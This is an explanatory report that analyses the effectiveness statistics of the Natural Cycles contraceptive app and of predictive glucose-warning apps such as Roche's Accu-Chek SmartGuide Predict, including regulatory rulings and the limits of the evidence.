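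A Swedish study gives more direct support. NICE's *Natural Cycles for monitoring fertility* (2021), a briefing from the body that advises England's health service, reports that women who had used condoms before the app had a Pearl Index of 3.5, compared with 8.1 for those who had taken the pill. All of these women could read that the app is 93% effective, which was about right for the whole group but overstated the risk for former condom users and understated it for former pill users. The company already has the data to tell a new customer which group she resembles.

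### What counts as perfect use

The FDA file gives a method failure rate of 0.6 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 0.8 in the company's manual. At that rate, days wrongly marked green caused about 44 of the 475 pregnancies. But the rate is calculated over all 7,353 woman-years, including those of women who used condoms on green days and women who hardly had sex. Someone who has unprotected sex on most green days should expect a rate above 0.6.

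The perfect-use rate also counts pregnancies from barriers that fail on red days. It needs a different denominator that includes only the time when women followed the instructions. *Natural Cycles app* (2021), a study of British users, counted only cycles in which the woman logged protected sex during the fertile window and no unprotected sex on fertile days.

Few cycles qualify as perfect use, because logging sex is optional. The ASA noted that users had recorded intercourse in only 32% of cycles, and that only 9.6% of cycles qualified. The main study it reviewed, *Perfect-use and typical-use Pearl Index of a contraceptive mobile app* (2017), had 22,785 women and 18,548 woman-years of data. 9.6% of that is about 1,800 woman-years, so a perfect-use Pearl Index of 1.0 implies only about 18 pregnancies, which is why the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5.

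The direction of any bias is unclear. Women who carefully log every act of sex are probably careful with condoms too, which would make perfect use look safer than it is for others. But a woman who forgets or prefers not to log unprotected sex on a red day will count as a perfect user, and any pregnancy that follows will raise the perfect-use failure rate.

The published perfect-use figure has risen from 0.5 to 2 since 2016, partly because its meaning changed. In *Fertility awareness-based mobile application for contraception*, Berglund Scherwitzl, Gemzell Danielsson and colleagues (2016) found 10 pregnancies from wrong green days in 2,053 woman-years and called the resulting rate of 0.5 the perfect-use Pearl Index. The company now calls this kind of figure the method failure rate. The 2017 study reported a rate of 0.5 for wrong green days and a separate perfect-use rate of 1.0.

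In August 2018 the FDA published two different perfect-use failure rates for Natural Cycles, both based on the same 15,570 women. Its file gives a Pearl Index of 1, while its press announcement gives 1.8%. The FDA did not explain the difference in either document. In both, it described the figure as the share of women who become pregnant while using the app for a year, without mentioning that it should apply only to perfect use.

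Natural Cycles lowered its stated perfect-use effectiveness from 99% in its March 2019 manual to 98% in an October brochure, *The Effective Hormone-Free Birth Control App* (2019). Its website says that the perfect-use Pearl Index varied between 1 and 2 in its studies, and that it reports 2 to keep users accurately informed. Choosing the less flattering number is to the company's credit. But the studies it cites for a Pearl Index of 2, one British and one American, came out in 2021, more than a year after the brochure. The company may have seen early results or rounded up the FDA's 1.8, but it mentions neither possibility in its explanation.

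A more recent edition of Natural Cycles' *User Manual / Instructions for Use* warns on its first page that 2 women in 100 become pregnant in a year of perfect use, but its summary of the clinical evidence still gives the older figure, a perfect-use Pearl Index of 1.

### Do seven pregnancies divide into five and two?

Natural Cycles' *Guidance for Healthcare Professionals* breaks the typical-use figure down by cause. It reports that 7 in 100 women became pregnant within a year, "5 from incorrect use" and "2 despite perfect use". It attributes 0.5 of those 2 to the app wrongly identifying a day as non-fertile.

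This looks like a count of pregnancies, but it can't be one. The 7 is a rate for all use, and the 2 is a rate for perfect use only. If f is the share of use that is perfect, and x is the Pearl Index for the rest, then

7 = 2f + x(1 − f)

Perfect use accounts for 2f pregnancies per 100 woman-years, which is less than 2 unless everyone always follows the instructions. Here is the result for three values of f.

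| Share of use that is perfect | Pregnancies during perfect use | Pregnancies during other use | Pearl Index for other use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 5.4 | 27 |

The top row is close to the ASA's 9.6%, with every cycle that lacked sufficient records counted as imperfect. The middle row applies if women who didn't log sex behaved like those who did, because 9.6% of all cycles is 30% of the 32% that had any data. The company's 2 could be a real count only if f were 100%, but then there would be no imperfect cycles to account for the other five pregnancies.

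On a more charitable reading, the rate would have been 2 pregnancies per 100 woman-years instead of 7 if every user had followed the instructions, assuming careless users would then have done as well as careful ones. GLOWM, an online textbook of women's medicine, also describes the gap between typical and perfect use as a measure of the consequences of imperfect use. It adds that the gap depends on how unforgiving a method is and how hard it is to use perfectly. So the company could fairly write that perfect use would prevent about five of the seven pregnancies.

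The typical-use rate and the method failure rate in the FDA file have the same denominator, so the pregnancies can be split by cause. Of 6.5 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, 0.6 came from days the app wrongly marked green and 5.9 from other causes, including broken condoms and unprotected sex on red days. The file doesn't give separate figures for those two causes.

### What users did on red days

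To meet the FDA's requirement for evidence that women can use the app correctly, the company relied partly on data about what users did. According to the FDA file in Innolitics, 29% of the women using the app for contraception had sex on red days. Asked how they protected themselves, 49% of red-day users named condoms, 25% withdrawal, 9% abstention and 6% a combination. Another 4% used no protection.

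The company also asked women who had reported no protection to explain why. Of these women, 47% were using withdrawal, 19% were knowingly taking the risk and 17% were trying to conceive. Only 2% did not know that red meant fertile. The FDA concluded that a very high percentage of users understood that they needed some form of contraception on red days.

That conclusion is fair, but it sets a lower standard than the app's instructions, which tell women to abstain or use a barrier. On its help pages, Natural Cycles classes sex with withdrawal on a red day as unprotected. By that rule, more than a quarter of the answers described incorrect use. The company's chart for doctors lists withdrawal as 80% effective with typical use, compared with 87% for condoms. Some of the women who gave those answers may have knowingly accepted the risk, while others may have believed they were following the instructions.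 A survey question about whether withdrawal counts as protection could have distinguished the two groups.

The evidence that women can tell whether the app suits them is thinner. The file cites the fact that 98.9% of users were between 18 and 45, which shows little because most adults know their own age. The labelling also warns that the app may not be right for women with a medical condition that would make pregnancy dangerous, and the age figure can't show whether those women realise the warning applies to them. A self-selection study of the kind that drug companies run would have recruited some of them and recorded what they chose.

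### One year, 13 cycles, five years

A woman choosing a contraceptive usually wants to know her chance of becoming pregnant within a certain time. The Pearl Index doesn't quite give her that, even though it looks like a percentage. A life-table rate does. The researcher divides the year into 13 cycles of 28 days and works out q for each cycle, meaning the share of women still using the method at its start who become pregnant during it. The chance of pregnancy over the year is then

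1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q₁₃)

The calculation includes women only until they stop using the method, so later cycles have data from fewer women but count as much as earlier ones.

Mauck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical group of 500 women. After 13 cycles, the life-table rate is 17.8% and the Pearl Index is 19.9. After 26 cycles, the life-table rate, which is cumulative, has risen to 26.4%, but the Pearl Index has fallen to 15.8. The Pearl Index falls because the most fertile couples and those who are slow to learn the method tend to conceive early, while careful or less fertile couples keep adding woman-years to the denominator. A company could therefore lower its Pearl Index by running a longer study. Three of the four people who wrote this commentary work in the industry, two of them for a company that develops contraceptives, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

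For Natural Cycles, the life-table failure rate is higher than the Pearl Index. The 2017 study found a Pearl Index of 6.9 and a 13-cycle life-table rate of 8.3%. Later cohorts show the same pattern, including the American cohort in *Contraceptive Effectiveness of an FDA-Cleared Birth Control App* (Pearson, Chelstowska and colleagues, 2021), which was followed for an average of 10.5 months.

| Cohort | Women | Woman-years | Typical-use Pearl Index | 13-cycle rate | Perfect-use Pearl Index |
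|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 countries (2017) | 22,785 | 18,548 | 6.9 | 8.3% | 1.0 |
| FDA file (2018) | 15,570 | 7,353 | 6.5 | – | 1 |
| United Kingdom (2021) | 12,247 | 10,066 | 6.1 | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| United States (2021) | 5,879 | 5,125 | 6.2 | 7.2% | 2.0 |

A Pearl Index of 6.9 would correspond to 6.7% over a year if the risk were constant. A rate of 8.3% suggests that the risk per cycle was higher later in the year, the opposite of the usual pattern. One possible reason is that new users see more red days, and have more unprotected sex as the green days increase. The difference is small enough that "about 7 or 8 in 100" would be a fair summary for a woman who uses the app for a whole year.

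In the 2017 study, 54% of users stopped within a year, which is not unusual for contraception. The *Independent Expert Fact Sheet on Natural Cycles* (2018) gives one-year continuation rates of 46% for the app, 47% for other fertility awareness methods and 43% for condoms. Dropout complicates the statistics, because a life table assumes that women who leave would have had the same risk of pregnancy as those who stay. A woman who deletes the app because she is pregnant breaks that assumption. The company tries to identify these pregnancies by email, and sometimes infers them from the woman's last temperatures.

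The users were also not typical of all women who might download a contraceptive app. The American study included only buyers of an annual subscription, who were 30 years old on average and mostly in stable relationships. In the British study, 83% had a university degree. A 20-year-old with a monthly subscription and a new partner might well have a higher risk of pregnancy. NICE reviewed five earlier studies and noted that the company had funded all of them and that none compared the app directly with another contraceptive.

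Without such a comparison, the app's rank depends on which failure rates are used for other contraceptives. For typical use of condoms, the 2018 fact sheet gives 18%, the company's current chart for doctors implies 13%, and NICE's briefing gives 8%. The app looks far more effective than condoms if their rate is 18%, but about the same if it is 8%. The company also places its app in the same effectiveness category as the pill, with 93% for both. The app's figure was measured in paying subscribers, while the pill's comes from a reference table, so the two groups of users may differ a great deal.

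The uncertainty grows over longer periods. A constant rate of 7% a year gives a five-year risk of about 30%. The 8.3% life-table rate gives 35%, and the 3.5% rate for former condom users gives about 16%. None of these cohorts followed women for close to five years.

The real risk could be lower, since failure rates tend to fall over time and fertility declines with age. In the invented data from Mauck and colleagues, repeating the first year's risk would predict 32% after two years, while the life table gives 26.4%. The risk could also be higher for someone who becomes careless after several years without a pregnancy. Since about half of users stop within a year, a five-year figure for many of them would cover several contraceptives used in succession.

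### Thirty-seven women at a Stockholm hospital

From September to December 2017, 668 women sought an abortion at one of Stockholm's largest hospitals, and 37 of them had been relying on Natural Cycles, according to Digital Health's *Swedish authorities complete assessment of Natural Cycles app* (2018). The case went to the Medical Products Agency, which supervises medical devices in Sweden.

Any contraceptive that many women use will appear among abortion patients, so whether 37 is many or few depends on how many women in Stockholm had the app. The Swedish Medical Products Agency therefore asked the company for monthly reports on its Swedish users. In *The assessment of Natural Cycles is completed*, the agency lists between 101 and 121 unwanted pregnancies a month from January to June 2018, or 676 in total, with a Pearl Index between 6.6 and 6.9. These figures imply about 20,000 active users.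 At 7 pregnancies per 100 women a year, that many users would have roughly 1,400 pregnancies a year, so 37 patients at one large hospital in four months are no sign that the app was failing more often than the company had stated.

The agency reached the same conclusion and found that the failures matched the clinical evidence behind the app's European certification. The yearly failure rate was therefore well calibrated for Swedish users as a group. The agency still asked the company to state the risk of unwanted pregnancy more clearly in the instructions and in the app, evidently because it thought users did not understand the rate well enough.

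Its check relied on monthly counts from the manufacturer, which could miss a woman who had an abortion and never told the company. Health care providers are a useful additional source because they see pregnancies whether or not the user reports them, and their reports started the investigation.

### "Highly accurate"

In Britain, three people complained to the ASA about a July 2017 Facebook advertisement that called Natural Cycles a "highly accurate, certified, contraceptive app" and a "clinically tested alternative to birth control methods". The company defended the first claim by citing the app's effectiveness of 93% with typical use and 99% with perfect use.

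In August 2018 the ASA ruled the advertisement misleading. It reasoned that consumers would take "highly accurate" to mean that the app was very reliable at preventing pregnancy. Since only 9.6% of cycles counted as perfect use, the company could not base an accuracy claim on the perfect-use results. With typical use, the app was comparable to barrier methods such as condoms but significantly less effective than implants and intrauterine devices, which require little effort from the user. The ASA accepted that the app could work as birth control and had no objection to "clinically tested alternative" on its own, but thought that next to "highly accurate" the phrase suggested that the app could replace the most reliable methods.

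Both sides had a point about the word "accurate". The algorithm was accurate in that it rarely marked a fertile day green, but a reader of the advertisement would care about whether she became pregnant, and most of that risk came from what happened on red days. The FDA authorized the app in the same month as the British ruling. The decisions don't contradict each other, because the FDA considered whether the app was effective enough to sell with the right warnings, while the ASA considered whether two words gave a false impression of how effective it was.

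### The machine-learning version of 2026

On July 17, 2026, the FDA cleared a new version of the app through the 510(k) route, using an older version as the comparison. According to FDA (2026), the old statistical algorithm still processes all the data. A machine-learning model then estimates the probabilities of ovulation and menstruation, and a "Decision Engine" selects which output to use for each woman and cycle. The model is locked, so it doesn't change as people use it.

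The company had data from more than 900,000 users. It trained the model on 70% of them, tuned it on 10% and kept 20% for the final test. After filtering, the test set contained 1,031,706 cycles from 111,446 women. To check whether the algorithms marked fertile days red, the company used a subset of 102,107 cycles in which women had logged reliable LH tests. It placed ovulation two days after the LH surge and counted that day and the five before it as fertile. Both algorithms ran without the LH results because those results determined which days counted as fertile.

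The share of fertile days correctly marked red rose from 99.26% to 99.42%, and the share of all days marked green rose from 48.03% to 48.41%. Assuming six fertile days in a 28-day cycle, that is about one more fertile day correctly marked red every 100 cycles and one more green day every nine cycles.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile days marked red | 99.26% | 99.42% |
| Wrong green days per cycle | 0.044 | 0.035 |
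| Cycles per wrong green day | 23 | 29 |
| Days marked green | 48.03% | 48.41% |
| Green days per cycle | 13.45 | 13.55 |

A user of the new version can therefore expect one wrong green day about every 29 cycles, or a little over two years, instead of every 23 cycles, which is about a fifth fewer. She also gains one green day about every nine cycles. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), a magazine for doctors, reports the company's statement that the update increases the number of green days "for many users". That may be true, because cycles vary widely around the average, but the average user will hardly notice the increase.

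The same figures show how cautious the app is. Of the 22 or so non-fertile days in a cycle, it marks 13 to 14 green and more than 8 red. More than 99% of green days are non-fertile, but only about 4 in 10 red days are fertile. The company has chosen to make users rely on condoms on many non-fertile days to avoid marking one fertile day green.

The test was for non-inferiority, meaning that the new version could be worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. For fertile days, the margin was 0.2 percentage points, or 0.012 extra wrong green days per cycle. The company justified this by noting that a user would go more than six years before the difference led to one extra wrong green day. For green days, the margin was 3.5 percentage points, or about one day per cycle. The new version passed easily, and on fertile days it was measurably better, since the confidence intervals for the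 two versions don't overlap.

The test didn't measure pregnancy. The company removed cycles in which a woman conceived, along with cycles that had too few temperature readings. Removing conception cycles must have had little effect on the percentages, even though those include the cycles in which a wrong green day led to a pregnancy. In 1,300 cycles, or 100 woman-years, the old algorithm would produce about 58 wrong green days, while the 2018 file implies 0.6 pregnancies from such days. Roughly one wrong green day in 100 leads to a pregnancy, since many women have no sex that day, use a condom anyway or are at the less fertile end of the window. Putting a fraction of a cycle back among 1,300 would barely change the 99.26% figure.

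Removing the cycles with few temperatures is probably the bigger limitation, because it excludes women who measure irregularly, and the app has less information about them. The women who logged LH tests may also have been unusually diligent.

If pregnancies from wrong green days fell by a fifth, the method failure rate would drop from 0.6 to about 0.5 per 100 woman-years, or one fewer pregnancy for roughly every 800 women who use the app for a year. The drop might be smaller, because the FDA summary doesn't report which fertile days the new version gets right, and an error the day before ovulation is much more likely to lead to pregnancy than one five days before. Showing such a small difference directly would take roughly 50,000 woman-years with each version, which may be why the FDA accepted fertile days as a substitute for pregnancies. The company could still publish the comparison once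 enough women have used the new version.

The typical-use rate will hardly change either way, because most pregnancies have other causes, and the company still states that the app is 93% effective with typical use and 98% with perfect use. The new model estimates a probability of ovulation, but women avoiding pregnancy still see a red or green day. The FDA summary includes no test of whether the probabilities are calibrated.

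### The Daysy study

Daysy, a rival product that combines a thermometer with an app, once had a reported typical-use Pearl Index of 1.3, about a fifth of Natural Cycles' rate. Chelsea Polis, a reproductive health researcher, published a commentary calling Koch and colleagues' analysis, which produced that figure, "fatally flawed".

Koch, Lermann and colleagues replied in June 2019 with *Clarifications concerning the commentary*. They thanked Polis for her review and acknowledged that their abstract and discussion had emphasised the Pearl Index more than the life-table analysis. Their affiliations included Valley Electronics, the company behind Daysy. The editor-in-chief of the journal *Reproductive Health* later withdrew their study because of suspected selection bias, according to *Reliability of Cycle Applications for Pregnancy Planning and Contraception*, a systematic review. Selection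 bias can easily produce a low failure rate, because if women who become pregnant are less likely to end up in the data, the count of pregnancies falls much more than the count of woman-years.

The review also rates even the best of Natural Cycles' studies, by Pearson and colleagues, as poor quality. But four of the studies found similar typical-use rates, between 6.1 and 7.0, and the Swedish agency's monthly figures fell in the same range. A customer comparing the two products before the retraction would have seen rates of 1.3 and about 7, and would reasonably have chosen the product with the less reliable evidence.

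Valley Electronics sued Polis for defamation over her criticism, and a federal court dismissed the suit.

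## Glucose forecasts: warnings of low blood sugar before it happens

Someone with a glucose sensor finds out within hours whether a forecast was wrong, while a woman who uses a contraceptive app may wait years. This quick feedback lets developers test glucose forecasts on millions of readings. The forecasts matter most to people who take insulin, because too much of it can push their glucose dangerously low. Doctors usually call a reading below 70 mg/dL low and treat one below 54 mg/dL as a more serious "level 2" event. Very low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness, and a sleeping person may not notice the early signs.

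### From the sensor to the forecast

A continuous glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, not in the blood. *Update on Patient Self-Testing with Portable and Wearable Devices* explains that an enzyme reacts with the glucose at a small electrode under the skin, producing an electric current proportional to the glucose level. Glucose takes several minutes to pass from the blood into this fluid, so the sensor lags behind when blood glucose is changing quickly. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the lag is ten minutes, it is already at 65 mg/dL when the sensor displays 85. Sensor readings are also affected by random noise and by systematic errors that can drift over time, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*.

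A forecast adds its own error to the sensor's. If the sensor is typically off by 10 mg/dL and the forecasting model by 20, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is typically √(10² + 20²), or about 22 mg/dL. The sensor adds little error in this example, but only because its errors are random. A sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too low all night will make every forecast too low. Developers may not notice, because they generally compare a forecast with the same sensor's later readings instead of blood samples, and a forecast could match those readings perfectly while being wrong by 30 mg/dL.

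### Two errors of 30 mg/dL

The usual summary of a sensor's accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), which averages the size of the error as a percentage of the true value:

MARD = average of |sensor reading − blood glucose| / blood glucose × 100%

Two people with a blood glucose of 60 mg/dL both need sugar. If one person's sensor shows 30 and the other's shows 90, both readings are off by 50%, and the errors count equally towards the MARD. But the person who sees 30 will eat sugar, which is the right treatment, even if she eats more than she needs. The person who sees 90 will probably do nothing, and might inject insulin for a meal.

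Error grids were designed to capture this difference. An error grid charts true values against measured ones, with zones that reflect how harmful the treatment prompted by a reading would be. The Clarke grid puts the reading of 30 in zone A, the best zone, and the reading of 90 in zone D, which covers dangerous failures to detect low or high blood sugar.

The newer Consensus, or Parkes, grid is more lenient. Its zone B covers errors that would change the treatment but have little or no effect on the outcome, and both of these readings fall in it. Companies often report the share of points in zones A and B together, so a forecast of 90 before a true value of 60 can count as a success.

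### Three forecasts in one app

Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict app makes three forecasts from a Roche sensor's readings. *Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App* (Herrero, Andorrà and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Roche and IBM, reports tests of these forecasts on data from 21 people with type 1 diabetes and 59 with type 2 who inject insulin several times a day, and 226 people with type 1 who use a pump. The recommended responses to the forecasts come from *Clinical Usage and Potential Benefits of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring Predict App* (Glatzer, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024), which Roche sponsored, and from Accu-Chek's user guides.

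| | Two-hour forecast | 30-minute low warning | Night forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Past glucose, logged carbohydrates and insulin, time of day | Past glucose, last logged carbohydrates | Glucose levels and trends, earlier night lows, logged carbohydrates and insulin |
| Screen | Curve with uncertainty bars | Notification | Green, yellow or red gauge |
| Advice | Act on the next 45 minutes, prepare for the rest | Check, then take 15 g of carbohydrate if needed | On yellow or red, consider a snack or less insulin |
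| Reported accuracy | Zones A and B: 99.8% at 30 minutes, 96.3% at two hours | Sensitivity 95.2%, specificity 98.9% | Sensitivity 55.3%, specificity 91.6% |

The app updates its two-hour forecast every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If 3.7% of the two-hour values fall outside zones A and B, that is about 11 a day, probably in clusters around meals and exercise. Roche reports that 98.7% of one-hour values fall within those zones. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* reports 97.5% for a rival app, based on almost 7 million one-hour forecasts for different users. These scores are less impressive than they look, because glucose is often fairly steady and a forecast that simply repeated the current reading would do well for much of the day.

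Roche shows more uncertainty in this forecast than in the other two. Accu-Chek's *Explore predictions with the mySugr app*, a guide to the same forecasts in a sister app, shows vertical bars around the curve that grow longer further into the future, and the company warns that the true value may still fall outside them. But the guide doesn't give the percentage of readings that the bars should contain. If it gave a figure, such as 90%, anyone with a record of forecasts and later readings could check whether that share of readings fell inside the bars. The user also has to judge from the colours and bars how likely she is to go low or high, without percentages.

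The three forecasts don't account for what the user will do next. If she eats or goes for a run in an hour, the curve will be wrong even if the model works as designed. The app also has no information about alcohol, stress or illness.

Users can choose what counts as low for the 30-minute warning, anywhere from 60 to 100 mg/dL. Herrero and colleagues found that the warning came an average of 16 minutes before the low. Accu-Chek tells users that carbohydrates usually take at least 20 minutes to have an effect. Many warnings must therefore come too late to prevent the low, although eating at once should make it shorter and milder.

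The app checks for a coming low every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If its specificity of 98.9% was calculated per check, even that small error rate of 1.1% would produce about three false positives a day. Several may belong to the same false alarm, so the user may get fewer than three false alerts. She would learn more from the number of false alerts per week than from the specificity.

The American company Dexcom has a similar warning called "Urgent Low Soon", which sounds when its system predicts a glucose level of 55 mg/dL within 20 minutes. Users can't change this threshold. Because it is so low, the alert goes off less often and for more serious lows, which may suit someone tired of alarms. Someone about to drive might prefer Roche's warning, set at 80 or 90. Neither company shows users how likely the predicted low is.

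### How many night warnings are real?

*Control of nocturnal hypoglycemia by CGM-based AI-enabled nocturnal hypoglycemia prediction* (2026), a study summary from Roche Diabetes Care, gives the risk of a low that each colour in the night forecast stands for: green is below 30%, yellow is 30% to 60%, and red is above 60%. Accu-Chek's user guide leaves these percentages out. Users can get a notification headed "Night Low Predicted!" on a yellow night, when the chance of a low may be under 50%.

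The validation figures can be used to calculate how often the warnings are right. The model classified 86.5% of all nights correctly. This overall accuracy is an average of the sensitivity and the specificity, weighted by how common lows were, so lows must have occurred on about 14% of nights. The rate of lows varies between groups, and the simulated patients in *Combining uncertainty-aware predictive modeling and a bedtime Smart Snack intervention* (Mosquera-Lopez, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues, 2024) had them on 24% of nights. Here is what the app's sensitivity and specificity would mean over 1,000 nights, if they were the same in every group.

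| Nights with a low | Real warnings | False warnings | Lows without a warning | Chance of a low after a warning | Chance of a low without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 80 | 22 | 26% | 2.5% |
| 14% | 77 | 72 | 63 | 52% | 7% |
| 24% | 133 | 64 | 107 | 67% | 13% |

In the middle row, about half the warnings are correct, and 63 of the 140 lows occur without a warning. A woman who considers preventing one low worth four unnecessary snacks has a decision threshold of 20%, so she should eat when her chance of a low is higher than that. In all three rows, this means eating after a warning and skipping the snack otherwise.

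This assumes that a snack always works. If it prevents only half of the lows, her threshold for eating doubles to 40%. Someone who has lows on 5% of nights should then ignore the warning, because the chance of a low after a warning is only 26%. In the middle row, a person with a threshold of 5% should eat every night, with or without a warning, so the forecast would be no use to her.

The choice of snack may also matter. *Bedtime Snack Composition and Overnight Glycemic Profiles in Children and Adolescents* compared four snacks in 12 young people with type 1 diabetes. Their glucose stayed in the target range for 86% of the night after carbohydrate with protein and 71% after carbohydrate with fat, but the trial was too small to rank the snacks. Accu-Chek suggests carbohydrate with both protein and fat, or a lower dose of long-acting insulin. Lowering the dose because of a false warning could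 do more harm than eating an unnecessary snack.

Roche starts its warnings at a 30% risk, which in effect treats one prevented low as worth about 2.3 needless snacks. Users can set their bedtime in the app but not the risk cut-offs. Someone who would want a snack at a 20% risk will see green on a night with a 25% risk, and Accu-Chek advises users to prepare for bed as usual on green nights.

Roche's model is not unusually poor, even though it misses so many lows. Its c statistic, which measures discrimination, is 0.859. *Transforming hypoglycemia prediction in adult type 1 diabetes* pooled results from 18 models and found an average of 0.888, but some of those models predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A model by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues reached 0.80 for the first four hours of the night and 0.71 for the next four. Predicting glucose that far ahead is hard, and Accu-Chek sensibly tells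 users to keep the sensor's ordinary low alarms on overnight.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms start to ignore them or switch them off. Glatzer and colleagues report that this "alarm fatigue" is not uncommon among sensor users, and that many are embarrassed when an alarm sounds in public. In *Post-hypoglycemic nocturnal hyperglycemia in type 1 diabetes*, a study of 755 people, those who had lows at night tended to use low alarms less, and set them at lower thresholds, than those who had none. Turning alarms off may have led to more lows, or frequent lows may have led people to turn their alarms off, and a comparison at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

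A false alarm can do direct harm if a device acts on it. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that could wrongly detect a blockage, sound an alarm and suspend insulin until the user responded. According to Newsroom America (2026), Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by October 28.

### When a heeded warning looks false

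A correct warning can look like a false alarm when the user acts on it and prevents the low. Suppose an app correctly gives a 50% chance of a low on each of 100 nights. If the user does nothing, she will have about 50 lows. If she eats a snack every time and this prevents half of them, she will have about 25, and her records will show about 75 warnings with no low afterwards. She may conclude that the app exaggerates. The company could make the same mistake if it retrained its model on those nights without knowing about the snacks. The new model would give lower risks for similar evenings and might stop warning her.

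A trial of another app, DailyDose, avoided this problem. In Oregon Health and Science University's *DailyDose Smart Snack Study for T1D on MDI*, adults with type 1 diabetes spent four weeks using the app, which predicted night lows and recommended a snack, and four weeks managing their glucose as usual, in random order. The researchers planned to measure the predictions' accuracy only in the usual-care weeks, when participants weren't following the app's advice. The trial enrolled 21 people, according to Syfrah (2023), a website that lists clinical trials. A trial that size can give a first estimate of how often lows occur, but it is far too small to detect an effect on rare emergencies.

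### Does the app prevent lows?

Much of the evidence for Roche's app comes from simulated patients. The largest study, Roche Diabetes Care's *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* (2026), used 204 "digital twins", which are computer models fitted to the glucose, insulin and meal records of real people with type 1 diabetes. One version simulated diabetes management with an ordinary sensor, and the other added responses to the three forecasts. The researchers tested three amounts of carbohydrate after a 30-minute warning.

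| Response to a 30-minute warning | Time below 70 mg/dL | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 4.0% | 151.6 |
| 5 g | 2.1% | 149.1 |
| 10 g | 1.1% | 153.4 |
| 15 g | 0.8% | 159.6 |

With 10 g, time below 70 mg/dL fell from about 58 minutes a day to 16, and the sensor's low alarms fell by 67%. Going from 10 g to 15 g reduced time below 70 mg/dL by only another four minutes a day and raised average glucose by 6 mg/dL. The researchers therefore preferred 10 g, less than the 15 g that Glatzer and colleagues had recommended in 2024.

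Most of the benefit seems to come from the 30-minute warning. *Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App*, an earlier study of 20 twins, tested the forecasts separately. The 30-minute warning alone cut time below 70 mg/dL from 4.2% to 0.46%, and adding the other two forecasts brought no further reduction. The night forecast, with a 30 g snack after a high-risk result, reduced low glucose by about 8 minutes a night but added about 11 minutes above 180 mg/dL. Whether that is a good trade depends on the person, but many would accept it because a low at night is usually more dangerous than a few more minutes of high glucose.

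Simulation lets researchers replay the same day with and without a warning, which is impossible with a real person. But the digital twins respond to warnings as the researchers programmed them to, so the study can't show how many people will sleep through a notification, turn it off after a week of false alarms, or panic and eat 40 g of carbohydrate.

The best evidence from real users so far is a 2026 study by Bogaarts and colleagues of 249 people who used the night forecast and had had at least one low at night. The researchers compared nights with and without a forecast, 8,158 in all according to The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care*. The odds of a low were 20% lower on nights with a forecast (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.95), and the odds of a level 2 low were 31% lower. High glucose was no more common. If lows would otherwise occur on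 14% of nights, an odds ratio of 0.80 would reduce that to about 11.5%, or one fewer low every 40 nights.

That would be a worthwhile gain for little effort, but the study can't establish that the forecast caused it. The researchers didn't assign nights at random or record what users did after a warning. The comparison may also be skewed because the app gives no night forecast when glucose is already at or below 70 mg/dL. Unless the researchers removed those nights, they are in the comparison group, which could make the forecast look protective even if everyone ignored it.

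Roche presents the result to the public with much more confidence. Roche's *The power of foresight* calls the findings "definitive" and level 2 lows "severe", a word diabetes specialists normally keep for lows in which the person needs someone else's help. Roche Diabetes Care is more careful in its summary of the study, writing that use of the forecast "is associated with" fewer lows and that preventive action by users is an assumption.

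A better test would hide the forecast on randomly chosen nights and leave the ordinary low alarms on. Roche is running a randomized trial of 270 people, but it compares the entire sensor system with finger-prick testing, according to Syfrah. A good result could therefore come from the sensor alone.

### Accuracy floors for sensors

The United States has numerical accuracy standards for the sensors that supply these forecasts. The FDA created a category for "integrated" glucose monitors, which can send readings to other devices such as insulin pumps, when it authorized Dexcom's G6 sensor in March 2018. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) wrote the special controls into the federal code. The maker must compare sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time, and adults' results must clear these floors:

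| Sensor reading | Readings close to the blood value | Readings not badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. The lower end of the confidence interval must exceed each required minimum, so a company with a small study needs a better result than one with a large study. The order also limits the worst errors. No sensor reading may be below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. The sensor may show a clear rise during a rapid fall in no more than 1% of readings.

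The FDA groups the results by sensor reading, which is the number the user sees. A reading of 90 mg/dL when blood glucose is 60 is off by 50%. The FDA requires errors that large to make up less than 1% of readings in the middle range, which could still allow two or three a day if the sensor takes 288 readings.

The FDA's minimum accuracy requirements apply to current glucose readings, not predictions. Makers must state the rates of true, false and missed alerts on the label, but the FDA doesn't require those rates to meet any standard. Dexcom's G6 also warns of impending lows, but according to Innolitics, the numerical acceptance criteria in its application came from the requirements for readings. A company could therefore meet every accuracy requirement and still sell a forecast that is usually wrong, as long as the label accurately reported those rates.

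### Sensors that read too low

The FDA also requires makers to check that the sensors they release meet the same specifications, because a study before sale can't protect users from a later manufacturing fault. On November 24, 2025, Abbott told customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. About 3 million of the affected sensors had gone to the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*.

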